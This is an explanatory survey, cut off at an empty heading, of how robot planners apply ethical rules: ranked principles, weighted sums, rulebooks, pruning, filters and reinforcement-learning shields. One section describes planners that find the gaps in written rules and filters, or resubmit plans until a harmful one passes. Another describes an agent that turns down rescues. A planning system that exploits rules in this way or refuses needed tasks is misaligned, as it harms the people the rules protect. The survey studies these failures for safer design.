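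1. In normal flight, the aircraft uses plans that engineers have already checked against the Rules of the Air, the regulations that pilots follow.
2. If none of these plans applies, or the aircraft has tried one without success, Ethan asks a separate planner for new plans.
3. The planner labels each new plan with the principles that it risks violating.
4. Ethan compares the plans using a policy that ranks the principles for the current phase of flight, and carries out the best one. If that fails, it tries the next best.

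The policy depends on the phase of flight because the same movement can be harmless in the air and dangerous on the ground. To compare two plans, Ethan ignores any violations they share and compares the worst remaining violation in each. Dennis explains in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* that Ethan prefers the plan whose worst remaining violation is less serious, or the plan with fewer violations if the worst ones are equally serious.

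The group took its test cases from discussions with a retired air force navigator and a private pilot. A higher rank means a more serious violation:

| Emergency | Plan | Principles at risk (rank) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes fail on the runway | Turn left | Own aircraft (1), runway lights (2) | Chosen |
| | Turn right | Own aircraft (1), a person (3) | – |
| | Go straight on | A crewed aircraft (4) | – |
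| Another aircraft approaches head-on and turning right has failed | Turn left | Rule to turn right (2) | Chosen first |
| | Return to base | Collision with aircraft (4) | Chosen second |
| | Emergency landing | Low-flying rule (2), objects on the ground (3), collision with aircraft (4) | – |
| Fuel is low and there is no safe landing site | Land on an empty road | Low-flying rule (2), critical infrastructure (4) | Chosen |
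| | Land under power lines | Own aircraft (1), low-flying rule (2), objects on the ground (3), critical infrastructure (4) | – |
| | Land in a field with people | Low-flying rule (2), people (5) | – |

On the runway, continuing straight violates only one principle, so a program that just counted violations would choose that option and risk hitting the crewed aircraft. In the fuel case, the road and the power lines both put critical infrastructure at risk. Ethan ignores this shared risk and rejects the power lines because they carry additional risks.

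The team examined the head-on case with a model checker, which let the other aircraft appear or disappear at any moment and tried every combination of plans succeeding and failing. It proved that whenever the chosen plan risked violating a principle, every other untried plan risked violating one at least as serious. Each of the four properties took less than half a minute to check.

These four properties do not cover the full ordering, though Dennis and colleagues say that similar properties can. If turning left had failed and Ethan had then wrongly chosen the emergency landing over the return to base, all four would still have held, because both plans risk a collision with an aircraft. Dennis and Slavkovik explain that, for the later version, the team replaced the planner with a component that labelled plans at random, so that the checker would go through every combination of violations.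 In another check, the team varied which landing sites were available and confirmed that the aircraft landed on a road only if there was no empty field.

Ethan can choose well only if the planner labels the plans correctly. In the test cases, the team wrote a fixed list of plans for each emergency instead of using a real planner. If a real planner overlooked people in a field, Ethan could rank that field as the best place to land.

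The labels also show only whether a plan risks violating a principle, not how likely or severe the violation would be. Ethan therefore ranks a plan that is certain to wreck the runway lights above one with a tiny chance of hitting a person. It ranks a plan that would kill five people equal to one that would kill one, because each violates the same single principle. Ethan defines a principle as forbidding both causing a harm and allowing it, so the program does not make the distinction that Foot considered so important. A designer could write separate principles for the two and rank causing harm as worse.

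### Strict ranking and weighted sums

One way to include severity is to score how badly each plan violates each rule. The robot can then compare plans using a strict ranking or a weighted sum, which can lead to different choices. A strict ranking, which engineers call lexicographic, compares plans on the most important rule and uses the next rule only to break ties. A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results.

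Take the three plans that prevent the fall, and score injury and property damage from 0 to 10. These scores are invented:

| Plan | Injury | Damage | Sum with injury × 5 | Sum with injury × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the soup and catch the person | 1 | 1 | 6 | 21 |
| Tip the cabinet | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Shove the person into the wall | 3 | 0 | 15 | 60 |

If injury ranks above damage, the strict ranking picks the cabinet, because nobody gets hurt. With a weight of 5, the sum picks dropping the soup, which causes a slight splash but saves the china. With a weight of 20, the sum also picks the cabinet. The sum picks the cabinet for any weight above 9, the soup for weights between 0.5 and 9, and the shove for weights below 0.5.

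With a strict ranking, the designer doesn't have to choose that number. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) note in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* that good weights vary a lot between driving situations and are easy to misinterpret. But a strict ranking can be absurdly rigid. A robot using one would burn down an empty house to save the visitor from a splash, because no amount of damage can outweigh even a minor injury.

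Large enough weights can reproduce a strict ranking when the scores have a limited range. Halder and colleagues' planner rounds each violation to one of a fixed number of levels and combines the levels into a single number, with the most important rule in the leading digits. With 11 levels, the cabinet gets 0 × 11 + 10 = 10, the soup gets 12 and the shove gets 33, the same order as in the strict ranking. However, this method treats two violations on the same level as equal. If the scores have no limit, any fixed weight eventually fails, because enough damage can outweigh it. *MoralityGym*, a benchmark from 2026, tests whether learned policies can follow ordered norms in trolley-style tasks.

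### Looking for the smallest violation

Ethan chooses from a list of plans, but a planner can also search for the plan that breaks the rules least. Engineers call this minimum-violation planning. Earlier methods for planning with formal rules looked for a plan that satisfied all of them and reported failure if there was none. In *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013), Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues instead gave each rule a reward and searched for the plan whose satisfied rules had the highest total reward. One of their motivating examples is a car that briefly leaves its lane to pass a parked car, because avoiding a collision matters more than staying in lane.

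A total reward is a weighted sum, so several minor rules can outweigh a major one. If three rules have rewards of 5, 3 and 3, a plan that breaks only the first earns 6, and a plan that satisfies only the first earns 5. Rewards of 4, 2 and 1 prevent this, because each is larger than the sum of the lower ones. These rewards work only because each rule counts as either satisfied or not.

### Rules that nobody has ranked

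People may agree that safety comes before comfort without agreeing on how to rank everything else. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for self-driving cars that works with a partial ranking. A rulebook is a set of rules, along with whatever priorities among them people have agreed on. Each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it. For a collision with a person, the measure might be the energy that the crash transfers to the body. No outcome is ruled out entirely, because the car must still act when every outcome is terrible.

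Plan *x* is at least as good as plan *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a more important rule that *x* violates less. In one of their examples, a car has four ways to deal with an obstacle in its lane:

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Too close to the obstacle | Crosses the lane line | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | Yes | No | Shortest |
| b | No | Yes | No | Second shortest |
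| c | No | No | Yes | Second longest |
| d | No | No | Yes | Longest |

Not getting blocked is the most important rule, and keeping the path short is the least important. The two rules in between, keeping clear of the obstacle and staying in lane, are not ranked against each other. Paths b, c and d therefore all beat a, and c beats d because it is shorter, but b cannot be ranked against c or d.

That is different from a tie. If b and c were equally good, b would also beat d, because c does. In the rulebook, b does not beat d, because the ranking of clearance against lane-keeping is still open.

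Censi and colleagues see this gap as useful freedom, because regulators could set the priorities that matter to the public and developers could fill in the rest to complete the ranking. If lane-keeping comes first, the car takes path b, and if clearance comes first, it takes path c. Halder and colleagues see the gap as a problem, because a rulebook can leave several solutions and somebody still has to pick one. A car that left the choice open while driving could also switch between b and c each time it replanned, and hit the obstacle as a result.

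The choice of ranking can matter more than this example suggests. In another test, Censi and colleagues made a car's planner register two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both coming slowly towards it. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres a second and needed about 13 metres to stop with the braking limit they set. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more time to slow down. When collisions that would be the car's own fault ranked as worse, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side, which protects the company from blame but makes the crash faster.

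Censi and colleagues conclude that engineers should not set such priorities themselves, and that national or global rules should come from informed public debate. Their production cars used about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in a dozen ranked groups.

### The robot that kept changing its target

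Even a complete ranking can leave two plans equal, and a robot can then get a worse result than either plan would have given. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) showed this with small wheeled robots in *Towards an Ethical Robot*. Robot A could simulate its own next actions and their effects. Robot H stood in for a human and could not detect a "hole", a marked area of floor 60 centimetres square that A's software treated as a hazard.

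The paper introduces A's rule with a simpler case, in which A has four possible actions and scores the danger of each from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

Under the rule, if the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here it moves ahead and to the right, and collides with the human at low speed before the human reaches the hole. A plain filter that banned all danger to humans would have removed all four actions.

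The rule strictly ranks the human first and the robot second. An unweighted sum would give the same answer here, because 4 + 4 is less than 10. If the collision scored 6 for each of them, the sum would be 12, and a robot that minimised it would let the human fall.

In the experiments, A compared about 30 actions every half second by simulating 10 seconds ahead for each one. The computer could do this because its simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time. There were three sets of runs:

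- **A alone:** A was heading for a goal on the far side of the hole and steered round it every time.
- **A and H:** H drove straight at the hole. A left its route and moved in front of H, whose own collision avoidance then turned it away. A succeeded in every run and went on to its goal.
- **A and two stand-ins:** H and a second robot, H2, headed for the hole from equal distances.

With two stand-ins, A saved one in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, explains that A had enough time to save one but sometimes wasted that time by "dithering". It started towards one robot, then changed course when it detected the danger to the other. The successes came partly from chance, because tiny differences in starting positions and times sometimes let A detect one robot's danger first and reach it before the other affected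 its choice.

A's program chose again every half second, with no memory of its previous choice. With one stand-in, this helped because H did not drive in a perfectly straight line, and each new simulation corrected the last prediction. With two stand-ins, it let A abandon a rescue that was going well.

The obvious remedy is for the robot to choose one person and stick with that choice. A reader's comment on Winfield's post quotes Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, in which robots that face two equally bad options pick one at random and do not reconsider. To see why this helps, suppose the robot is 5 seconds away from each of two people, in opposite directions, and both will reach a hole in 7 seconds. If it goes straight to either, it arrives with 2 seconds to spare. If it heads towards one for 1.5 seconds and then turns round, it reaches the other after 8 seconds, 1 second too late.

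Commitment would probably have prevented most of the 14 complete failures, though the group did not test it. It might also have produced more double rescues, since those happened when A saved the first robot quickly. The robot should still update its route to the person it has chosen, because this made the single rescues reliable. It also needs conditions for giving up, such as when the person stops, the robot can no longer arrive in time, or a much better option appears. Otherwise it might keep heading towards somebody who is already safe while the other person falls.

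Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought such a rule should come from ethics, not engineering. That is a good reason not to rank two people by age or status, but a weaker reason to avoid a coin toss, which treats both people equally and would almost certainly have saved more of them.

### Whether a ranking puts a price on every rule

A defender of Nozick's side constraints could object that ranking violations defeats the purpose of having constraints. Once a violation has a score, the robot can treat it like any other drawback and accept it in return for something else.

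The objection holds for weighted sums that include the goal. Suppose a planner minimises time in seconds plus 100 times the injury score. A safe plan takes 240 seconds, and a plan that slightly injures somebody (a score of 1) takes 120. The totals are 240 and 220, so the planner chooses the plan that injures somebody because it is two minutes faster.

A designer can prevent this by allowing violations only when no permitted plan exists. In the notation used for filters:

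- if *F*(*P*, *K*) is not empty, choose a plan from it;
- otherwise, choose the plan in *P* with the least serious violations.

The safe plan then wins, however slow it is. A strict ranking that puts the goal last gives the same result, because a plan with no violations beats any plan with one. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) ranks plans this way, using travel time only to choose between routes that violate the safety rules by the same amount.

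Scheutz and Malle started to build the two-stage version into their robot software. When a planned action is on a list of impermissible actions, the program looks for a permissible alternative, which may mean requesting a whole new plan from the planner. A separate moral reasoner evaluates whether to override the ban only if the program finds no alternative. One reason to override it would be that not taking the action is worse. If the reasoner does not recommend an override, the plan fails.

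By contrast, the agent in *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) uses its ranking at every step. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, it replaces its next action whenever another would lead to a preferable state. Because its preferences concern avoiding hazards, it turns down rescues in hazardous areas when it has a preferable alternative. A ranking that leaves something out, as this one leaves out the victims, can do more harm when the agent applies it at every step.

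One weakness of allowing violations only as a last resort is that ordinary inconveniences become dilemmas if a designer writes goals as constraints. Halder and colleagues describe a car that must either stop making progress behind a broken-down vehicle or leave its lane to pass. Most people would want it to pass. But if a care home made "finish the round on time" a constraint, its robot would face a dilemma whenever it was running late, and might break a minor privacy rule to catch up.

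The other weakness is that the least bad plan on a short list can be terrible, such as pushing the person aside when that is the only candidate. The robot should first try to find more plans, and the list should always include stopping and asking for help. Otherwise, a false reject could cause harm. For example, a robot that mistook a coat for a person might reject a harmless plan and then choose a worse one.

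### Duties that begin with a violation

Someone who breaks a rule for a good reason may still have to make amends. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) cites an example from the philosopher W. D. Ross, in which a person can prevent a serious accident only by breaking a promise. Ross distinguished prima facie duties, which count for or against an act, from what a person ought to do all things considered. Preventing the accident is the right choice, but the promise still counts against it. Ross thought the person then has a duty to make it up to whoever was let down.

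Philosophers call such requirements contrary-to-duty obligations, because they apply only when somebody has failed in another duty. A robot that has to hit something should sound a warning first. A robot that has splashed somebody with soup should cool the burn and apologise. In the temporal logic used for the cellar hatch, the rule about burns is

G(person burned → F burn treated).

A plain filter can make little use of this rule in a dilemma. "Drop the soup, catch the person and treat the visitor's foot" and "drop the soup, catch the person and carry on to the dining room" both injure the visitor, so the filter removes both. A ranking places the plan that includes treatment higher, because the other plan has an additional violation. As with the do-no-harm test, the designer must make sure that the burn still counts in the score after it is treated.

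Ethan does not handle contrary-to-duty obligations separately. Dennis and colleagues point out that these obligations start to apply only after a violation, whereas all of Ethan's principles apply at the same time.

Such duties are also hard to express in logic, as the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963. In a robot version of his puzzle, the robot ought to bring a patient his medicine at noon. If it is going to do so, it ought to tell him that it is coming, and if it is not, it ought not to tell him that. At noon the robot is helping somebody who has fallen, so it will not bring the medicine on time. In a simple deontic logic, the first two rules imply that the robot ought to say it is coming, while the third, given that it is not coming, implies that it ought not to. A program that worked out its duties from what should have happened would give the patient false information. The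 program has to reason from the fact that the robot will be late, and tell the patient about the delay.

To meet duties like these, a robot must record which rules it has broken. Scheutz and Malle describe a program that, when it overrides a ban, keeps the action on the list of impermissible actions and stores the alternatives it considered. Once the connection was back, the care robot could then tell the supervisor that it gave the painkiller without permission after trying several times to ask.

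## Filtering finished plans or building the rules into the search

Engineers can apply an ethical rule at three points in planning. A separate filter can test each plan once the planner has finished it. The planner can drop a partial plan as soon as it breaks the rule. Or engineers can write the rule into the planning problem, so plans that break it no longer count as solutions. The choice affects how likely the robot is to find a permitted plan and how much people must trust the planner.

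These options are easiest to explain with a planner that searches. Such a planner starts with a description of the current state and a list of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, which change the state. The planner tries actions in different orders, works out the state each order leads to, and extends the most promising partial plans until one reaches the goal.

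### Testing finished plans

A filter that tests finished plans can work without access to the planner's internals, and it needs facts and predictions only once a plan arrives. If these are correct, the filter blocks every plan that breaks a rule.

However, this doesn't guarantee that the robot gets a plan. In the soup case, pushing the person aside is the quickest route, so a planner without the rule may spend most of its time completing plans that begin with a push, all of which the filter then rejects.

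### Pruning partial plans

A planner that prunes during its search drops "push the person" at once, along with every longer plan that begins that way. Two early planners, TLPlan and TALPlanner, did this with rules written in temporal logic. According to *SHOP2* (2011), they could explore any part of the search space that avoided the "bad" states and their successors. Their designers wanted to guide the search rather than make the plans ethical, but the mechanism is the same. Some guardrails also steer a language model as it writes a plan.

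Pruning removes no permitted plans, so a planner that would eventually examine every possibility will still find a permitted plan if its model of the world contains one. If it finds none, the model contains none, which a filter on finished plans cannot establish by itself.

The method works only for rules that a partial plan can break irreversibly. Pushing someone breaks the rule "never push a person" no matter what the robot does next. Opening the cellar hatch does not yet break the rule that the robot must close it afterwards, so the planner has to keep that partial plan.

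Pruning also doesn't always save time. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) points out that a constraint never adds solutions. It can shorten the search by cutting off partial plans that looked promising but led nowhere, or lengthen it by removing the solutions that were easiest to find, so its effect on search time is unpredictable.

The tests can still be a separate program, but the planner has to call that program at each step and act on the result. The tests must also be fast. If each simulation takes a thousandth of a second and the planner examines a million partial plans, the tests alone take about 17 minutes.

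### Writing the rules into the problem

Some rules are easy to write into a planning problem. Krarup and colleagues enforce the deontological test by deleting every action with a negative value from the planner's list. For their do-no-harm test, they add a marker for each harm to record whether the robot caused it, and extend the goal to require that no harm caused by the robot remains at the end. Every plan for the altered problem then passes the corresponding test, and if the altered problem has no plan, no permissible plan exists.

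The utilitarian test takes much more computation. It lists every possible set of facts, then uses the planner to check whether the robot can reach each one, starting with the most valuable. With 20 facts there are 1,048,576 sets, and the planner may have to run for many of them.

Rules about time need extra bookkeeping. Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues (2025), in *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning*, present programs that automatically translate such rules into a form ordinary planners can use. For the hatch, their method amounts to adding a fact, "hatch rule satisfied", which becomes false when the robot opens the hatch and true when it closes it. The goal then requires this fact to be true, so a plan that opens the hatch must also close it, even if the planner cannot read temporal logic. For a rule that must always hold, one of the programs works backwards through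 each action to find what must be true beforehand for the rule to hold afterwards, and adds that to the action's preconditions. Mantenoglou and colleagues prove that this translation neither adds nor removes any valid plans.

Building the rules into the search requires engineers to describe the actions and rules in the planner's language before the search begins. If the planner's model has no fact for "the patient agreed to this", the rules cannot take consent into account. Engineers can give the same translated problem to different planners, but no separate component checks the resulting plan before the robot acts.

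### Ranked values in a hospital

*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) puts a robot's ethical values and its ordinary goals into one planning problem. Each value is a temporal logic formula with a rank. The planner compares two plans at the highest rank where they differ. One plan is better if it satisfies everything the other satisfies at that rank and at least one thing more.

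Their example is a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds people in its way. It can ask them to move, which causes a delay, or sound a loud horn, which annoys them and is dangerous near the operating theatre. Its first value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to annoy anyone. Its goals are to reach its destination and to do so without delay. A setting that Grandi and colleagues call the degree of morality determines where the goals rank:

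| Rank of the goals | Blocked far from the theatre | Blocked near the theatre |
|---|---|---|
| Below both values | Ask | Ask |
| Between the two values | Sound the horn | Ask |
| Above both values | Sound the horn | Sound the horn |

The middle setting suits an urgent delivery to an operation in progress. Grandi and colleagues would rule out the last setting because it puts the goals above safety.

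This system ranks plans instead of banning them. But the robot can always do nothing, so a top-ranked value against a dangerous action works much like a filter. If the robot could only get past people near the theatre by using the horn, it would stay where it was. The ranking doesn't protect anyone when doing nothing is also dangerous.

Grandi and colleagues prove that comparing two given plans takes polynomial time, but that deciding whether any plan satisfies all the values is PSPACE-complete, like the utilitarian test. They also define conflicts that arise from every possible starting state, and engineers could check for these before the robot goes into service.

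The framework assumes one robot, actions whose results are certain, and surroundings that are known and do not change by themselves, so it does not cover a person walking towards an open hatch. According to *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025), several other methods that evaluate whole plans also assume that results are certain. When results are uncertain, a strict rule can easily remove every plan. In the paper's example, Hal has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla without permission. If he waits two hours for a delivery, he has an 84% chance of dying. If he takes hers, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them dies. A ban on any risk of death rules out both options. The paper's planner instead picks the course of action with the lowest probability of an outcome that a foreseeably better choice could have avoided.

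Engineers can also write rules into the problem as costs. In *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025), a language model turns principles such as privacy into specific rules, a person corrects the rules and rates their importance from 1 to 5, and a standard planner minimises the total cost. The system displays the plan beside one made without the rules so the person can see their effect. Like other designs that include the goal in the weighted sum, this one does not guarantee that the plan will follow any particular rule.

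### Which method solves more problems

Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, compared pruning with three ways of writing a rule into the problem. Each task had one condition that had to stay false throughout the plan, and the planner had 30 minutes:

| Method | Plans found (573 solvable tasks) | Proofs that no plan exists (290 unsolvable tasks) |
|---|---|---|
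| Add the rule to every action | 43 | 37 |
| Track the rule with an automaton | 93 | 40 |
| Define "rule broken" once and refer to it | 152 | 65 |
| Prune states that break the rule | 271 | 83 |
| Prune, and predict unavoidable violations | 279 | 139 |

The translated problems did badly mainly because the rules were long lists of forbidden combinations, which became enormous when the software rewrote them in the form the planner needed. Newer translations may do better. Two programs by Mantenoglou and colleagues produced problems with an average of seven or eight actions, compared with about 21,000 for an older program. Using the new programs' translations, a planner solved 238 and 246 of 280 tasks, about as many as with the older program, which still did best on problems with hundreds of constraints. Mantenoglou and colleagues did not compare their programs with pruning.

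The last row of the table depends on finding traps, which are sets of states from which the robot cannot reach its goal without breaking the rule. Suppose a robot carrying hot soup to the dining room must stay half a metre from people. It goes through a door that locks behind it and enters a narrow passage where somebody is sitting. It has not yet broken the rule, but it can no longer reach the dining room without doing so. A planner that detects the trap avoids the door.

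Prediction helped only slightly in finding plans but much more in proving that none existed. When a robot's list of plans is empty, such a proof could show that the planner didn't miss a good one. Even the best method in the table failed to find a proof for about half of the unsolvable tasks, and none of the tasks involved ethics.

Engineers can also combine the methods by writing the rules into the problem and then testing the finished plan with a separate filter. This second test takes little computation, and it can catch a mistake in the planner or in the translation of the rules. It catches fewer mistakes if the filter shares the planner's model of the world. If that model wrongly records the hatch as closed, both will accept a plan that leads somebody over it.

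### How many plans the planner should propose

Suppose 5 per cent of a planner's proposals are permitted and the filter makes no mistakes. If the planner makes ten independent proposals, the chance that the filter removes them all is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The planner would need to make 59 proposals to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

An empty list is more likely if the proposals resemble one another. If the ten plans form two groups of five near copies, and each group passes or fails as a whole, the planner has in effect made only two proposals. The chance that both groups fail, leaving the list empty, is then 0.95², or about 90 per cent.

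Planners can easily produce near copies of the same plan, because the best plans often differ only in details. Some planners return a chosen number of the best plans. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) describes how several of them avoid returning the same plan twice. After finding a plan, the planner rewrites the task to rule out that plan but keep all other solutions, then searches again. A robot could use this method to avoid proposing a rejected plan again, but the next plan might be the same push from the other side.

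Diverse planners look for plans that differ more substantially. In *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011) measure the difference between plans by their actions, by the states they pass through, or by which actions make later ones possible. They want to offer a few good options to a user whose preferences the planner does not know, and they assume the user is less likely to find plans that differ in these ways equally attractive. The same reasoning seems to apply to a filter whose rules the planner does not know. They also worry that a person could not inspect a long list. This is less of a problem for a program, though finding many plans still takes time.

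Engineers can also specify which differences between plans matter. *From Stories to Cities to Games* (2026) describes planners that divide the possible plans into a grid, with one dimension for each feature the user cares about. For the soup robot, the features might be whether it touches the person and whether it speaks to them. A planner required to fill all four cells would have to propose a plan in which the robot speaks to the person without touching them, which is close to plan D.

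Telling the planner which constraint its plan violated can help even more. If the planner then stops proposing pushes, and the permitted share rises from 5 to 30 per cent, the chance that the filter removes all ten of ten independent proposals falls from 60 to about 3 per cent. The explanation has to be complete. In an example from Krarup and colleagues, two of a plan's three actions are bad. Either one is enough to reject the plan, but a planner given only one of them may replace it and keep the other. Their method can also identify the full set of actions that the planner has to avoid.

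More proposals also give the filter more chances to accept a plan it should reject, as when a robot plans again after a rejection. If the filter passes 2 per cent of violating plans and the planner makes fifty independent proposals that all violate a constraint, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. Diversity increases this risk. If the fifty plans formed five groups of near copies, and the filter gave every plan in a group the same verdict, the chance would be about 10 per cent.

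A better planner reduces both problems. Assume that the filter passes every permitted plan and 2 per cent of the others:

| Share of proposals that are permitted | Permitted plans that pass, per 1,000 proposals | Violating plans that pass | Share of passing plans that violate a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 19 | 28% |
| 30% | 300 | 14 | 4% |

With the weaker planner, more than a quarter of the plans that pass the filter are bad, even though it catches 98 per cent of violations.

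### Rules that a plan obeys only in their wording

These calculations treat the filter's mistakes as random. A planner that searches hard for the cheapest plan may instead find the filter's mistakes systematically.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the plans that break no written rule still cause the harm the rules were meant to prevent. A planner that chose at random among the passing plans would pick a harmful one 1 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the harmful plans are always faster than the others, because they use a shortcut the rules were meant to prevent. A planner that picks the fastest plan will then choose a harmful one whenever it has found one. The chance of this is about 10 per cent if it compares 10 independent passing plans, 63 per cent if it compares 100, and almost 100 per cent if it compares 1,000.

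This happens only if the harmful plans are faster than the others. If they were no faster, the chance of choosing one would stay at 1 per cent however many plans the planner compared. The danger is therefore greatest when a rule makes the goal much harder to reach and a plan can avoid that difficulty without breaking the rule as written.

For example, suppose engineers give the blood-delivery robot a new action, edging forward until people step aside, and forget to list annoyance or danger among its effects. In the planner's model, a plan with this action reaches the destination without delay and without annoying or endangering anyone. At every setting of the degree of morality, including the most ethical one, the planner would choose this plan over one that involves asking.

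*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) cites two well-known illustrations of a related problem. A robot that has to reach a place may break a vase on the shortest path, and a robot sent for coffee might kill everybody ahead of it in the queue. Both are thought experiments about harms that the instructions left out. They support the conclusion that a planner that compares plans only by cost will accept any harm omitted from its problem description if that lowers the plan's cost. This also follows from how such planners work. The examples don't show how often carefully written ethical rules leave gaps that allow harmful plans with lower costs.

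One response is to describe harm more generally. Klassen and colleagues define a plan's harmful side effects by how it affects the agency of others in the same environment, and look for plans that minimise those effects. This may cover harms that nobody thought to list, but it requires a model of what the others can do.

Keeping a separate filter also helps, especially if it tests for the same harm in a different way. For example, a rule in the planning problem might ban the action "push", while the filter simulates the plan and checks for contact with a person. A plan to edge forward into someone would satisfy the rule, but the filter would probably reject it. If the planner can resubmit plans without limit, it may eventually find a harmful one that the filter accepts.

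### Testing before a mission, at each plan or at each action

Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School do much of the testing before the robot leaves. In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (2013), Brutzman, Davis and colleagues write an underwater vehicle's mission as a chart of goals. Each goal ends in success or failure, and only that result determines what the vehicle does next. In their example, the vehicle searches area A, takes a sample there if the search succeeds, searches area B, meets another vehicle and returns. If it fails to get the sample, it goes straight home.

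Because the chart has no loops, a person can play the part of the vehicle, answer yes or no to each question, and try all 18 possible runs of this mission. A mission specialist can then approve the orders and accept legal responsibility for errors in them.

The ethical constraints are conditions that must hold before each goal begins and while the vehicle pursues it. Breaking one counts as failing the goal. A later version, in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022), adds "constraint" as a third result besides success and failure, because an ethical problem often calls for a different next step from an ordinary failure. It also allows loops if they have time limits. Software can prove before launch that no run of the mission breaks a constraint, but the proof assumes that the vehicle will recognise when it is about to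 break one.

The vehicle still has to run tests during the mission, because a permitted plan can become a violation halfway through. In a case from the 2013 paper, a vehicle is following an enemy submarine when the submarine enters a marine preserve where the vehicle may not go. Continuing to follow it would now be illegal, so the vehicle either returns to base or refers the decision to a commander.

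How quickly a robot notices such a change depends on how often it tests its plan. Suppose a home robot's plan takes a minute and consists of six ten-second tasks, and somebody steps into its path at a random moment. If the robot tests only new plans, it finishes the plan without noticing. If it tests before every task, it notices after five seconds on average, or after a quarter of a second on average if it tests every half second.

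Tests that run often must be quick, and a test of a single action can miss a violation that depends on the rest of the plan, such as leaving a hatch open. A robot could address both problems by recording the facts behind each verdict, such as "the hall is empty", and repeating the full test only when one of them changes. Between full tests, it would quickly check each action for sudden dangers.

### Permitted tasks that break a rule together

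Suppose a robot may open the cellar hatch to air the cellar, as long as it closes the hatch later, and may turn off the hall light to save electricity. Another rule forbids leaving the hatch open in the dark. A filter that tests each task against the hall as it is now, with the light on and the hatch closed, will pass both tasks. But if the robot turns off the light while the cellar is airing, the two tasks together break the rule.

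The filter can catch this by testing the second task against the state that the first will produce. If the robot switches back and forth between tasks, the filter may also have to consider the order of the actions. Two tasks of five actions each can combine in 252 orders, and three such tasks in 756,756. Testing each action against the current state takes much less computation and would stop the robot from turning off the light, but it might also leave the robot stuck partway through both tasks.

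Some rules forbid combinations of actions that are each allowed alone. Writing such rules into the planning problem works well if one planner handles all the tasks together. Many of the rules that Steinmetz and colleagues tested allowed a vehicle to use each stretch of road but not certain combinations of them, so a planner had to consider the whole journey.

Some combinations involve information rather than objects. A care home might let its robot tell visitors which ward a resident is in and what each ward treats. A visitor who asks both questions learns the resident's diagnosis, even if the questions come a week apart. To prevent this, the filter needs a record of what the robot has told that visitor, and if the home has several robots, they have to share that record.

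## Learned policies and learned parts of the filter

Many robots choose their actions with a learned policy instead of searching for a plan. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, often in a simulator, and receives a number called a reward after each one. Over many attempts, it learns a policy that earns as much total reward as possible.

A policy rewarded for speed will learn to push people aside if that gets the soup to the dining room sooner. Engineers could subtract reward for each push, but the policy would have to push some people before it learned from the penalty, and it might still push someone in a new situation. A filter can block the push in both cases. But the policy proposes one action at a time, so the filter has no complete plan to test and must predict where each action could lead.

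### How a shield looks ahead

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought shields to reinforcement learning. A program builds the shield in advance from a rule in temporal logic and a rough model of how the surroundings can respond to each action. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the calculation:

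1. Mark every state that breaks the rule.
2. Mark every state in which the surroundings could force the robot into a marked state, whatever the robot does.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.
4. During operation, permit an action only if no response from the surroundings could lead to a marked state.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow. Once opened, the valve has to stay open for at least three seconds, and it lets in up to 2 litres a second. The shield stops the policy from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because another 6 litres could fill the tank. Safety filters with recovery policies look ahead in a similar way, but this shield is also designed for the worst possible response from the surroundings.

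That assumption can rule out every action. A delivery drone, for example, cannot guarantee that it will avoid a collision if other aircraft may move in any way. Koenighofer and colleagues also describe shields that permit an action if the robot could afterwards keep the chance of harm over a fixed number of steps within a limit. Such a shield evaluates each risky action as if it were the last risky one. With a limit of 10 per cent, it could permit an action with a 6 per cent risk four times in a row, for a total risk of about 22 per cent.

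A shield, like pruning during a search, cannot enforce a rule that the robot must close the cellar hatch at some later step. A rule with a deadline, such as "close the hatch within a minute", works better because the shield can calculate the last moment at which the robot can still obey.

### What the policy learns behind a shield

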